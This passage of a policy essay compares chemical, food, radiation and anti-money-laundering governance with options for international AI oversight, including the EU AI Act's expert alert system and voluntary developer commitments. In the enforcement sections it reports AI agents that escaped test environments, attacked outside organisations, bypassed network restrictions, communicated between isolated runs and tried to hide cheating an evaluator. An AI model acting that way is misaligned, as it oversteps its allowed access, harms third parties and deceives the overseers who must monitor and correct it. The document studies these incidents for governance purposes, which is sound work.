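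The EU adopts the treaty's list into its law almost automatically, because the European Commission must update the EU's list after each treaty decision. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 30.6.2026 amending Regulation (EU) 2019/1021* (2026) adds chlorpyrifos without any of the 22 exemptions, since the EU had already stopped approving it as a pesticide. Such a regulation applies directly in every member state, so no national parliament has to act.

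Parties to the treaty must report how much of each listed chemical they produce and trade, but they did not agree on a procedure for handling non-compliance until 2023, 18 years after their first conference.

An AI treaty that worked this way could list capabilities, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help. Experts would screen each capability against agreed criteria, assess its risk and evaluate possible controls. Governments would then decide whether models with that capability needed outside testing or tighter restrictions.

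The listed item would be hard to define, as it sometimes is for chemicals. The Stockholm committee disagreed over whether to identify medium-chain chlorinated paraffins by their chlorine content or their molecular formulas, and governments eventually accepted either definition. A model is much easier to alter than a molecule, so a developer could aim to stay just outside a narrow definition. Chlorpyrifos took almost five years to go from screening to a binding ban. Most models would be obsolete by then, so the list would also have to cover broad capabilities.

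### Why chrysotile asbestos is still unlisted

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires less of governments, yet a few of them have blocked its decisions for years. Each of the 167 parties states whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, and exporting countries must make sure that their companies comply. This procedure, called prior informed consent, does not ban the chemical. A committee of experts recommends adding a chemical to the list after countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted it, but the conference of the parties can add it only by consensus.

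Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer and is still common in roofing and cement pipes in poorer countries. In 2006 the conference agreed that chrysotile met all the criteria for listing. Five years later Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected, according to Insurance Journal (2011). A handful of countries blocked the listing again at the eighth conference in 2017. One specialist quoted in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* called this "the tyranny of the minority".

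Canada, once a major exporter, eventually banned asbestos at home and dropped its opposition to the listing, but other countries continued to block it. *UN Convention Defiled*, a campaigner's account by Kazan-Allen, names Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan as the opponents in 2023. Six parties opposed the listing on 7 May 2025, and the conference postponed the decision again (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025). Governments will return to it at their next meeting, in Panama City, tentatively from 19 to 30 April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

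Governments have failed to list other recommended chemicals besides chrysotile. They approved two of the ten listings that experts had recommended by the 2025 conference. The insecticide chlorpyrifos was among the eight that failed. The Stockholm and Rotterdam conferences met in Geneva during the same fortnight, and on 4 May the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos. Four days later, the Rotterdam parties gave up trying to agree on informed consent, a milder measure that Russia opposed.

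Two differences between the treaties help to explain this. At the Stockholm conference, as under the ozone treaty, the other parties can outvote a lone objector. A government also has less reason to object there, because it can stay outside the new ban. Russia is not bound by a Stockholm addition until it ratifies it, whereas a Rotterdam listing applies to all parties. The Rotterdam listing of carbosulfan, for example, took effect for all of them on 22 October 2025. It is unclear from the chlorpyrifos case which difference mattered more.

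In 2023, supporters of reform tried to bypass the veto by proposing a new annex for blocked chemicals. The consent procedure would have applied among the countries that ratified the annex. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority and narrowly failed.

Some countries resist listing chemicals because of consequences that the treaty does not prescribe. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency in hazardous pesticide* reports that Uruguay and Venezuela opposed listing paraquat, a weedkiller, because they expected a listing to hinder trade. Brazil worried that private certification schemes would treat a listing as a reason to bar a pesticide from certified farms. Observers answered that the main schemes already classed the chemicals as hazardous.

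An AI version of informed consent would list types of model that a developer could offer abroad only if the importing government had received the safety evidence and agreed. A listing wouldn't ban a model, but insurers and large customers might well treat it as a warning not to buy. If so, developers' home governments would resist a listing almost as strongly as a ban, and under a consensus rule any one of them could block it.

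### How a food standard becomes a defence in a trade dispute

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies created in the early 1960s, writes international food standards. Nearly every country belongs to it. JECFA, a joint expert committee of the two agencies, provides the scientific advice on residues of veterinary drugs. Its members estimate how much of a substance a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. They divide the highest dose that had no harmful effect in the most relevant study by a safety factor.

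Ractopamine, for example, is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. In a study of human volunteers, a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect on the heart. JECFA divided this by 50 and rounded down to get a safe daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram, or 60 micrograms for a person weighing 60 kilograms. It then proposed residue limits to keep people well below that amount. At the limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, a 300-gram steak would contain 3 micrograms.

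Government delegates negotiate the proposed limits, and the Commission adopts them by consensus or, if that fails, by a simple majority of votes cast. No country has to apply the resulting standard, but the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, usually called the SPS Agreement, has given Codex standards legal weight since 1995. Under Article 3, a national measure that conforms to the Codex standard is presumed to comply with WTO rules. A government may choose a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification, which normally requires a risk assessment. Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5 allows a provisional measure, but the government must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

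Because of this presumption, a government that adopts the Codex limit is fairly safe from a trade complaint, while one that sets a stricter limit may have to defend its science before a WTO panel and face retaliation if it loses.

### Beef hormones and a two-vote majority

The European Community banned growth hormones in cattle during the 1980s and stopped imports of beef from treated animals in 1989. JECFA had concluded that residues of the hormones were safe when farmers used them properly. The Codex Commission declined to adopt standards for the hormones in 1991. It adopted the standards by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect.

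The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban at the WTO and won in 1998. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes, confirmed that a government may choose a higher level of protection than Codex standards provide, and that a complainant must first make a case against the stricter rule. The Europeans lost because their studies dealt with the dangers of hormones in general and did not assess the risk from residues in meat.

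The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef anyway, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against European goods worth US$116.8 million a year, and Canada against goods worth C$11.3 million. Both countries imposed tariffs of 100 per cent, and the American list included Roquefort cheese and truffles. In 2009 the EU and the United States compromised. The EU admitted a quota of hormone-free beef without duty, and the United States gradually withdrew its tariffs.

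The vote on limits for ractopamine was even closer. In July 2012 the Commission adopted them by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions, after they had been stuck at the last stage of the Codex procedure for four years. The EU, China and Russia opposed the limits. European food safety experts had criticised the study behind them because it had only six volunteers, one of whom withdrew after heart symptoms. China argued that its consumers eat more offal, where residues are higher.

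The vote changed the legal position more than it changed trade. The EU, China and Russia kept their restrictions, and several large American meat companies later stopped using ractopamine so they could sell to China.

Both disputes were partly scientific, but delegates were also voting on who would have the advantage in a trade case. Governments already disagreed over hormones before the SPS Agreement took effect in 1995, but the agreement gave exporters a strong reason to force a vote and importers a strong reason to resist one. Codex lost some of its reputation as a technical body as a result, and a two-vote majority did little to persuade the losing side that the science was settled.

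Enforcement of the presumption has also weakened. In December 2019 the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to stall the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the case.

Under a comparable rule for AI, a country that required outside testing before admitting a model would be presumed to act lawfully if the test followed an international standard. The UN Panel could supply the scientific assessment, as JECFA does, but a separate body would have to write the standard. The rule would mainly help importing countries that fear retaliation from the states where developers are based.

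Part of the legal basis already exists in the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. It contains a similar presumption, which a complainant can rebut, for product rules that follow international standards. The agreement covers goods, such as a medical device that contains AI. A model that customers use over the internet probably counts as a service and falls outside the agreement.

### How a cancer estimate became a dose limit

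Radiation standards have become part of national law without a central treaty vote. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly created in 1955, estimates how much radiation people receive and what harm it does. Its members are scientists from 31 designated states. Velasco and colleagues note that UNSCEAR has stable funding from the regular UN budget and reports directly to the Assembly, but depends on others to act on its findings.

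The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent organisation of specialists founded in 1928, is usually the first to decide how much radiation risk is tolerable and what dose limit follows. The UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR) may not make these decisions. ICRP members choose their own successors, and no government approves their advice.

The present dose limit for workers shows how this process works. In the 1980s scientists recalculated the radiation doses that survivors of the atomic bombs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had received, and by then more of the survivors had developed cancer. For both reasons, UNSCEAR's 1988 report put the risk of fatal cancer well above earlier estimates. Within two years the ICRP raised its own estimate for workers from 1.25 to 4 per cent per sievert, the unit of radiation dose.

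The old limit was 50 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year. A worker who received that dose every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 sieverts. The risk of fatal cancer from that total was 2.5 per cent on the old estimate and 8 per cent on the new one. The ICRP cut the limit to an average of 20 millisieverts a year, which would reduce the risk over the same career to 3.2 per cent.

| Year | Body | What it did | Who decides | Whether states can refuse |
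|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | UNSCEAR | Raised the estimate of cancer risk | Scientists from its member states, normally by consensus | Nothing to refuse |
| 1990 | ICRP | Recommended an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years | Its own members | Yes |
| 1996 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Published the limit in its safety standards | A board of 35 governments, by simple majority | Yes, except in projects that the agency assists |
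| 1996 | EU | Put the limit into a directive | Ministers, by qualified majority | No; member states had until May 2000 to apply it |

The process took 12 years to reach the EU's deadline, and not every country followed. The American nuclear regulator revised its rules in 1991 but kept the annual limit of 50 millisieverts.

An expert finding can pass from one body to the next faster when the later bodies are ready to act. In April 2011 the ICRP recommended a much lower dose limit for the lens of the eye, after evidence that cataracts form at lower doses than scientists had thought. The IAEA included the new limit in its standards the same year. EU governments adopted it in 2013 and had until February 2018 to put it into national law, so most of the delay came at the legislative stage.

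Nobody designed this arrangement as a single system, and the ICRP has no duty to act on an UNSCEAR report. The arrangement works largely because the same specialists meet in all these bodies and regulators trust them. Developing their own limits would also be expensive for most governments. But a mistake or questionable assumption can pass through every stage. The limits rest on the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small, and critics have long argued that this overstates the danger at very low doses. Because so many regulators rely on the ICRP, few examine that question independently.

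An AI relay could begin with a finding by the UN Panel that a certain kind of safeguard often fails. A technical body would then recommend a test and state what failure rate it considered tolerable. Standards organisations could adopt the test, and national regulators could then require it.

But AI has no equivalent of the ICRP. Government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have some of the expertise but are not independent of their governments, and companies employ many of the other specialists. AI also lacks a common unit like the sievert, so national regulators would find it harder to adopt another body's limit without repeating that body's work.

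### Opting out or blocking everyone

A government that dislikes an expert finding can reject it for itself or try to block it for everyone. Parties to the Rotterdam Convention cannot opt out of a listing, so those with an asbestos or pesticide industry to protect veto it. The Stockholm Convention lets parties opt out of new bans, which still apply to the other parties. This has probably allowed the Stockholm parties to ban more chemicals than they could have under a consensus rule.

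With an opt-out, the states that matter most may stay outside the rule. When India accepts a pesticide ban ten years late, the ban still reduces use in other countries. But if the two or three states with frontier AI developers opted out of a testing requirement, it would cover hardly any developers. An AI treaty with an opt-out would therefore also have to require importing countries to admit only tested models, so that developers would have to test the models they export even if their home states opted out.

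A presumption would suit that arrangement because it would protect importing countries that enforced the test, without requiring the home states to consent to each new rule. Small countries would benefit most from this legal protection, because they could not bear retaliation for years, as the EU's experience over hormones suggests a large market can. But the home states would have to accept the presumption in advance, as governments did when they joined the WTO, and they would then have good reason to fight over every standard it covered.

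These systems also differ in what happens when a government does nothing. Most Stockholm parties are bound by a new ban unless they object, and the EU must copy the ban into its own law. A regulator that ignores an ICRP recommendation usually does not have to explain why. If governments found automatic acceptance too strong for AI, each could instead agree to apply a recommended test within a year or publish its reasons for refusing. This would keep adoption voluntary but require governments to respond.

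## Expert alerts to a regulator: the scientific panel under the EU AI Act

The European Union already sets a deadline for a regulator to consider scientists' formal warnings about AI models. Under the AI Act of 2024, a panel of independent experts can send a warning called a qualified alert to the AI Office, which then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks.

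### Sixty experts with no current ties to developers

Article 68 of the Act establishes the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission selects up to 60 experts through an open call for renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

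During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare relevant interests, including those of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. These rules would disqualify the four UN Panel members who work for big American technology firms. They do not exclude former employees, so Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, could join.

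The European Commission appointed all 60 experts on 1 June 2026. Most are academics, according to the Commission, and 11 come from outside the EU and its three partner countries. One of the 11 is Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

Besides sending alerts, the panel helps develop methods for evaluating models and advises on which models pose systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most advanced models). It also supports national regulators that ask for help.

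The experts are more independent of companies than of the regulator they are supposed to alert. The Commission formally appoints the chair, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat. The rules provide a fee for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts that experts prepare on their own initiative. The lack of a fee is a small disincentive, but a well-supported alert could take weeks to write.

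### What the AI Office must do with an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the experts can issue an alert if they have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, after which its developer must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

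Suspicion is a low standard of evidence, which makes sense when developers hold most of the data. The voting rule is more demanding, since a majority of all members must support an alert. A full panel therefore needs 31 votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The alert must give a contact point at the company, the relevant facts and the experts' reasons.

Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to evaluate it and either launch measures or close it. The AI Office can ask for more information, which delays the deadline. If it launches measures, it must first inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and three panel members then advise the Commission.

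The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it closes an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the experts' request for information. The regulation also does not name alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish. The AI Office must therefore decide what to do about an alert, but it could close one without the public ever hearing of it.

The Commission can use most of its powers without an alert, so an alert mainly forces it to decide by a certain date. This matters most when the AI Office has overlooked a risk or would prefer to leave a powerful company alone.

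### Where duty ends and discretion begins

The Commission's powers become more intrusive from Article 91 to Article 93. Companies must comply at each stage, but the Commission can choose whether to go on to the next.

| Stage | What is compulsory | What the Commission can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information, Article 91 | The company must supply what the Commission asks for | Whether to ask |
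| Evaluation of a model, Article 92 | The AI Office must consult the Board first, and the company must give access | Whether to evaluate, and how much access to demand |
| Measures, Article 93 | The company must comply or risk a fine | Whether to request compliance, safeguards, or the model's restriction or withdrawal |
| Fine, Article 101 | The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply | Whether to fine, and how much, up to the legal maximum |

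*Article 92* of the AI Act names a qualified alert as an occasion for the European Commission to investigate systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to examine a model's weights and source code, inspect and change its internal state while it runs, and receive the same access as the developer's own staff. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It may appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a further call for applicants.

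A company can be fined for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. But it needs preliminary evidence that the company has broken the law as well as a risk of serious damage, so an alert showing only that a model is dangerous would not be enough.

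### A hypothetical alert

In an invented example, researchers publish evidence in March 2027 that a model on sale in Europe can break into hospital networks without human help. Three members of the EU panel begin to draft an alert and want to see the developer's test results.

The experts cannot demand these results themselves. To request them through the AI Office, a rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must show that the task would be impossible without the results. The AI Office has two weeks to process the request, and the Commission agrees to send it to the developer, which has three weeks to reply.

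Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the reply. The other 57 members must rely on what those three can tell them without breaching confidentiality. 34 members vote for the alert, and it reaches the AI Office on 3 May.

The AI Office must decide by 17 May how to respond to the alert. It could close the alert, and the developer would go on selling the model. In this example, it launches an evaluation, and the evaluators find that the safeguards fail in one in five attempts. The Commission asks the developer to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and the developer refuses. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, it must give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. If the developer's worldwide turnover is €40 billion, the fine could reach €1.2 billion.

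After the vote, the regulator has only one deadline, 17 May. The evaluation, the request for measures and the fine could each take months, and the hospitals would remain exposed unless the Commission ordered emergency measures.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December the Commission had not announced any qualified alert. Instead, the experts have worked with the AI Office on its own inquiries.

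The main inquiry concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about such incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

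The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

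This was faster and less confrontational than an alert, but it worked because the AI Office was already interested. The experts have not yet had to decide whether to vote for an alert that the AI Office did not want. The panel first met in person only on 23 November, so the lack of alerts is weak evidence of how the system will work.

The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including evaluations and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what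 developers declare about their own models.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents because they happened during testing, and the Act exempts research activities. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the law covers such failures.

The same problem could limit alerts. Both grounds in Article 90 refer to a general-purpose AI model, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The experts could certainly issue an alert about a model on the market, but an alert about a more capable one still inside a laboratory would be open to challenge. Yet the summer's incidents suggest that such models can already harm outsiders.

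Later amendments have not reduced the Commission's powers to request information or evaluate models. In the AI Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, Articles 91 and 92 show no changes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The main addition was the July regulation, which specified how much access evaluators can demand.

### Two panels and one incident

The UN Panel also studied the Hugging Face breach in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026. The Panel describes how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. It concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

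The UN experts relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. They could not require OpenAI to hand over anything else. The EU experts' questions went to companies that must answer the Commission and can be fined for misleading it, though the experts still depend on the AI Office to see the replies.

Confidentiality also prevents the EU panel from filling the gaps in the UN Panel's evidence. Bengio sits on both panels, but he could not include a developer's confidential test results, obtained through the Commission, in a UN report. Most governments will therefore learn only what the Commission or the companies choose to publish. The UN Panel's brief rests on thinner evidence, but any government can read it.

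No government had to reply to the brief. The experts reviewed safety practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power but recommended none of those practices.

### An alert without a regulator

Governments could copy the EU's alert system without creating an international regulator. The UN Panel would send alerts to named governments, such as those of the developer's home country and the countries where the developer's model had caused damage. Each government would have to state publicly within, say, 30 days what it knew, whether it had questioned the developer, and what it intended to do. It could answer that it planned to do nothing, but unlike the AI Office, it would have to give its reasons.

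The UN Panel could issue alerts as thematic briefs without needing a new kind of document, but issuing them quickly would be harder. The brief on the Hugging Face breach appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and was still unedited. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting working groups release special reports as preliminary drafts before the full expert committee finished with them. The Panel could release a short alert the same way and publish the longer analysis later.

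The UN panel would also need a voting rule for alerts, because seeking consensus could delay a warning or weaken its wording. A majority would be 21 of its 40 members. Members who disagreed could publish their reasons alongside the alert, so governments would know how contested it was.

Without access to company data, the UN Panel would probably raise more false alarms than the EU panel, and a mistaken alert could damage a company's business. The UN Panel could reduce this risk by giving the developer a few days to correct factual errors before it publishes an alert. Governments with the legal power to question developers could also promise to do so after an alert and to publish whatever they learned that was not confidential.

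Governments would have to create the duty to reply. A group of willing states could promise to answer without waiting for the others. If the United States stayed out, the duty would not bind the government with the most influence over OpenAI and Anthropic. Other governments could still put pressure on a developer through their replies, particularly by announcing that they would stop buying its model. In their next update to the General Assembly, the UN Panel's co-chairs could list the governments that had missed the deadline.

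The EU experts could base an alert to the AI Office on a UN brief without any new agreement, because Article 90 allows them to include any information they consider relevant. If 31 of them had done this in September, the AI Office would have had to decide within two weeks whether to act on the UN Panel's findings, although OpenAI could have argued that the models involved were exempt as research.

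## Holding governments and companies to voluntary commitments

The EU's AI Office can fine developers, but most of their promises about frontier AI appear in declarations with no legal force. Such a promise can still constrain a company or government if outsiders can tell whether it is kept and breaking it has serious consequences. Many countries have rewritten their laws to meet non-binding standards on money laundering, but the promises AI developers made in 2026 are much easier to ignore.

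### Wording that others can check

In November 2026, a group of governments and developers signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers committed to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that allowed no independent evaluation could claim that it had not been appropriate, and nobody could disprove the claim.

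The table compares this promise with an invented one that outsiders could check.

| What accountability needs | The Paris Call | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | Support for outside testing "as appropriate" | Two outside testers get 30 days with every frontier model before its release |
| A baseline | None | The number of models tested this way in 2026 |
| Regular reporting | A standard format for non-sensitive test results, but no dates | A report every January |
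| Outside review | No reviewer | An auditor compares the report with the testers' own records |
| Publication | A shared public repository of test results | The same repository, with the auditor's verdict on each company |
| A consequence | None | Signatory governments stop buying from a company that fails twice |

It is easy to overlook that a company can fully keep a voluntary commitment without changing anything, if it was already doing what it promised. Six American companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before.

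### How the Financial Action Task Force grades countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, is the strongest example of accountability without legal force. Its 40 recommendations set out how governments should prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, for instance by making banks identify their customers. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, although no treaty obliges them to.

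Governments check one another's performance through mutual evaluations. A team of experts, mostly officials from other countries, studies a country's laws and then spends about two weeks there interviewing regulators, police and banks. The team grades the country on each of the 40 recommendations and, separately, on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. It grades outcomes because a government can pass all the recommended laws and never enforce them. Delegates from other governments debate the draft report, and the final version is public.

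Countries with poor grades face a closer review. In the fourth round of evaluations, failing grades on 20 of the 40 recommendations were enough to trigger one. The country then normally had a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to place it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. A listed country agrees to an action plan with deadlines and reports on its progress several times a year. A separate "black list" covers the worst cases.

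Monaco went through the whole process. European evaluators published a critical report in January 2023, and the FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Two years later, the FATF gave the country's reforms preliminary approval, but inspectors still had to confirm them on site (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). The FATF removed Monaco from the list in October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It kept Vietnam on the list and warned the country about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

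The grey list does not formally restrict transactions. The pressure on a listed country comes from banks and investors, who treat it as a greater risk, and from their regulators. After the October decisions, the US Treasury's financial crimes office told American banks to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). For the black list, the FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

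### What listing costs a country

Economists cannot measure the effect of listing simply by comparing listed countries with others, because a government that supervises its banks badly may also be mismanaging the economy in ways that deter investors. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the two effects using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017.

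They had too few listings to control at once for the many factors that might matter, such as growth, debt and political stability. They therefore used the lasso, a machine-learning method that keeps only the factors that help to predict a result. They ran it once to find the factors that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict listing, and then controlled for both sets. Leaving out a factor that influences both inflows and listing would make listing look more or less harmful than it is.

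On average, listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, or $3.8 billion for a country with an economy of $50 billion. There are reasons to be cautious about this large estimate. The method can correct only for measured factors, and the sample leaves out rich financial centres such as Monaco. The effect may also vary widely between countries.

A later study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026), combined data on bank transactions, capital flows and exchange rates to look for a sudden break at the moment of listing. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the listing date, which suggests a much smaller immediate effect. But banks can see a listing coming and may cut their exposure during the evaluation, so comparing the periods just before and after the decision probably misses part of the loss.

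Verastegui Lira also found that countries regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after they left the list. This fits what is known about correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks so that those banks can make international payments. Once they have closed such accounts, they may be slow to reopen them. A reformed country therefore continues to receive less money because of failures it has already corrected. An AI company on a public list would also risk lasting harm from failures it had corrected.

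Both papers measured how listing affects capital, and neither estimate shows that governments reform because they lose capital. The political scientist Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors restrict access to capital, and that governments competing for it change their laws in response. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), a conference paper that was still in progress, questions this explanation. Finance ministers may also reform because they dislike getting bad grades in front of their peers. If so, regular meetings between the reviewers and the governments they review would matter as much as the market's reaction.

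### Why powerful states escape the list

In 2016, FATF evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns a company. Congress passed a law in January 2021 that required companies to declare their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF has never put the United States on its grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on its black list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

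The FATF decides by consensus, so a large member's allies can protect it. Banks would also find it almost impossible to avoid the United States, because they need dollars. This kind of pressure works best on countries that depend on foreign finance, and frontier AI developers are based in countries that depend on it least.

For AI, grading companies might therefore be better than grading their home states. Developers compete for customers, investors and insurers, any of whom could use a published grade. A developer with a bad grade might lose contracts even if its own government took no interest. But buyers would need alternatives nearly as good, and some would probably prefer the most capable model to the best-graded one.

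It is also unclear whether the FATF has reduced money laundering, because criminals do not report how much they launder. Reviewers can confirm that a government has passed laws, trained supervisors and convicted offenders, but the harm is hard to measure. Reviewers of AI commitments could have the same problem if they counted tests and policies without checking whether models had become safer.

### The health panel that governments could ignore

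The UN has already tried independent review of voluntary promises, with a much weaker result. In 2016, the Secretary-General appointed experts to an Independent Accountability Panel to review progress under a global strategy for the health of women, children and adolescents. Governments, donors, companies and charities had made voluntary pledges under the strategy, which runs until 2030. The panel's framework had four stages: monitor, review, act and remedy.

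The experts could carry out only the first two stages. They published reports in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Their last came in July 2020, ten years before the end of the strategy they were supposed to track. In it, they found that the Covid-19 pandemic had cut health and social services for women, children and adolescents by a fifth.

The health experts had independence, international standing and access to data. But they chose a new theme for each report, such as adolescents or private companies, so readers could not track each signatory's performance from year to year as they can with FATF grades. No government had to reply to the panel's recommendations, and no bank, buyer or regulator had a reason to use its findings. The panel also depended on a health partnership that hosted it at the World Health Organization. The partnership's members included governments and donors that had made pledges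 under the strategy.

The UN Panel on AI has more members and a firmer mandate from the General Assembly. But if it only added a chapter on voluntary commitments to its yearly report, its findings would probably have as little effect, because nobody would have to respond to them.

### What developers and governments have promised on AI

AI developers have signed so many declarations since 2023 that they are hard to keep track of. The table lists the main ones that someone could compare with the UN Panel's evidence.

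| Commitment | Who promised what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 20 companies: publish a safety framework and do not release a model whose risks they cannot keep below their own thresholds | Nobody in particular |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework, February 2025 | Developers that choose to take part: answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks | The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them |
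| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations: voluntary cooperation. Some developers: share data on AI use and test models in more languages | Nobody in particular |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and developers: common evaluation methods, incident reporting, outside testing "as appropriate" | Nobody in particular |

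The Seoul commitments are the most specific about what a company must not do. They also set a deadline for signatories to publish their frameworks, the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, METR had found published frameworks from only 12 of the 20 companies, which is a poor result given that the task was to write and publish a document.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the commitments to check. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety report until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and the commitments don't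 appoint anyone to settle such disputes.

The best evidence on compliance concerns an older set of commitments, which companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and two colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

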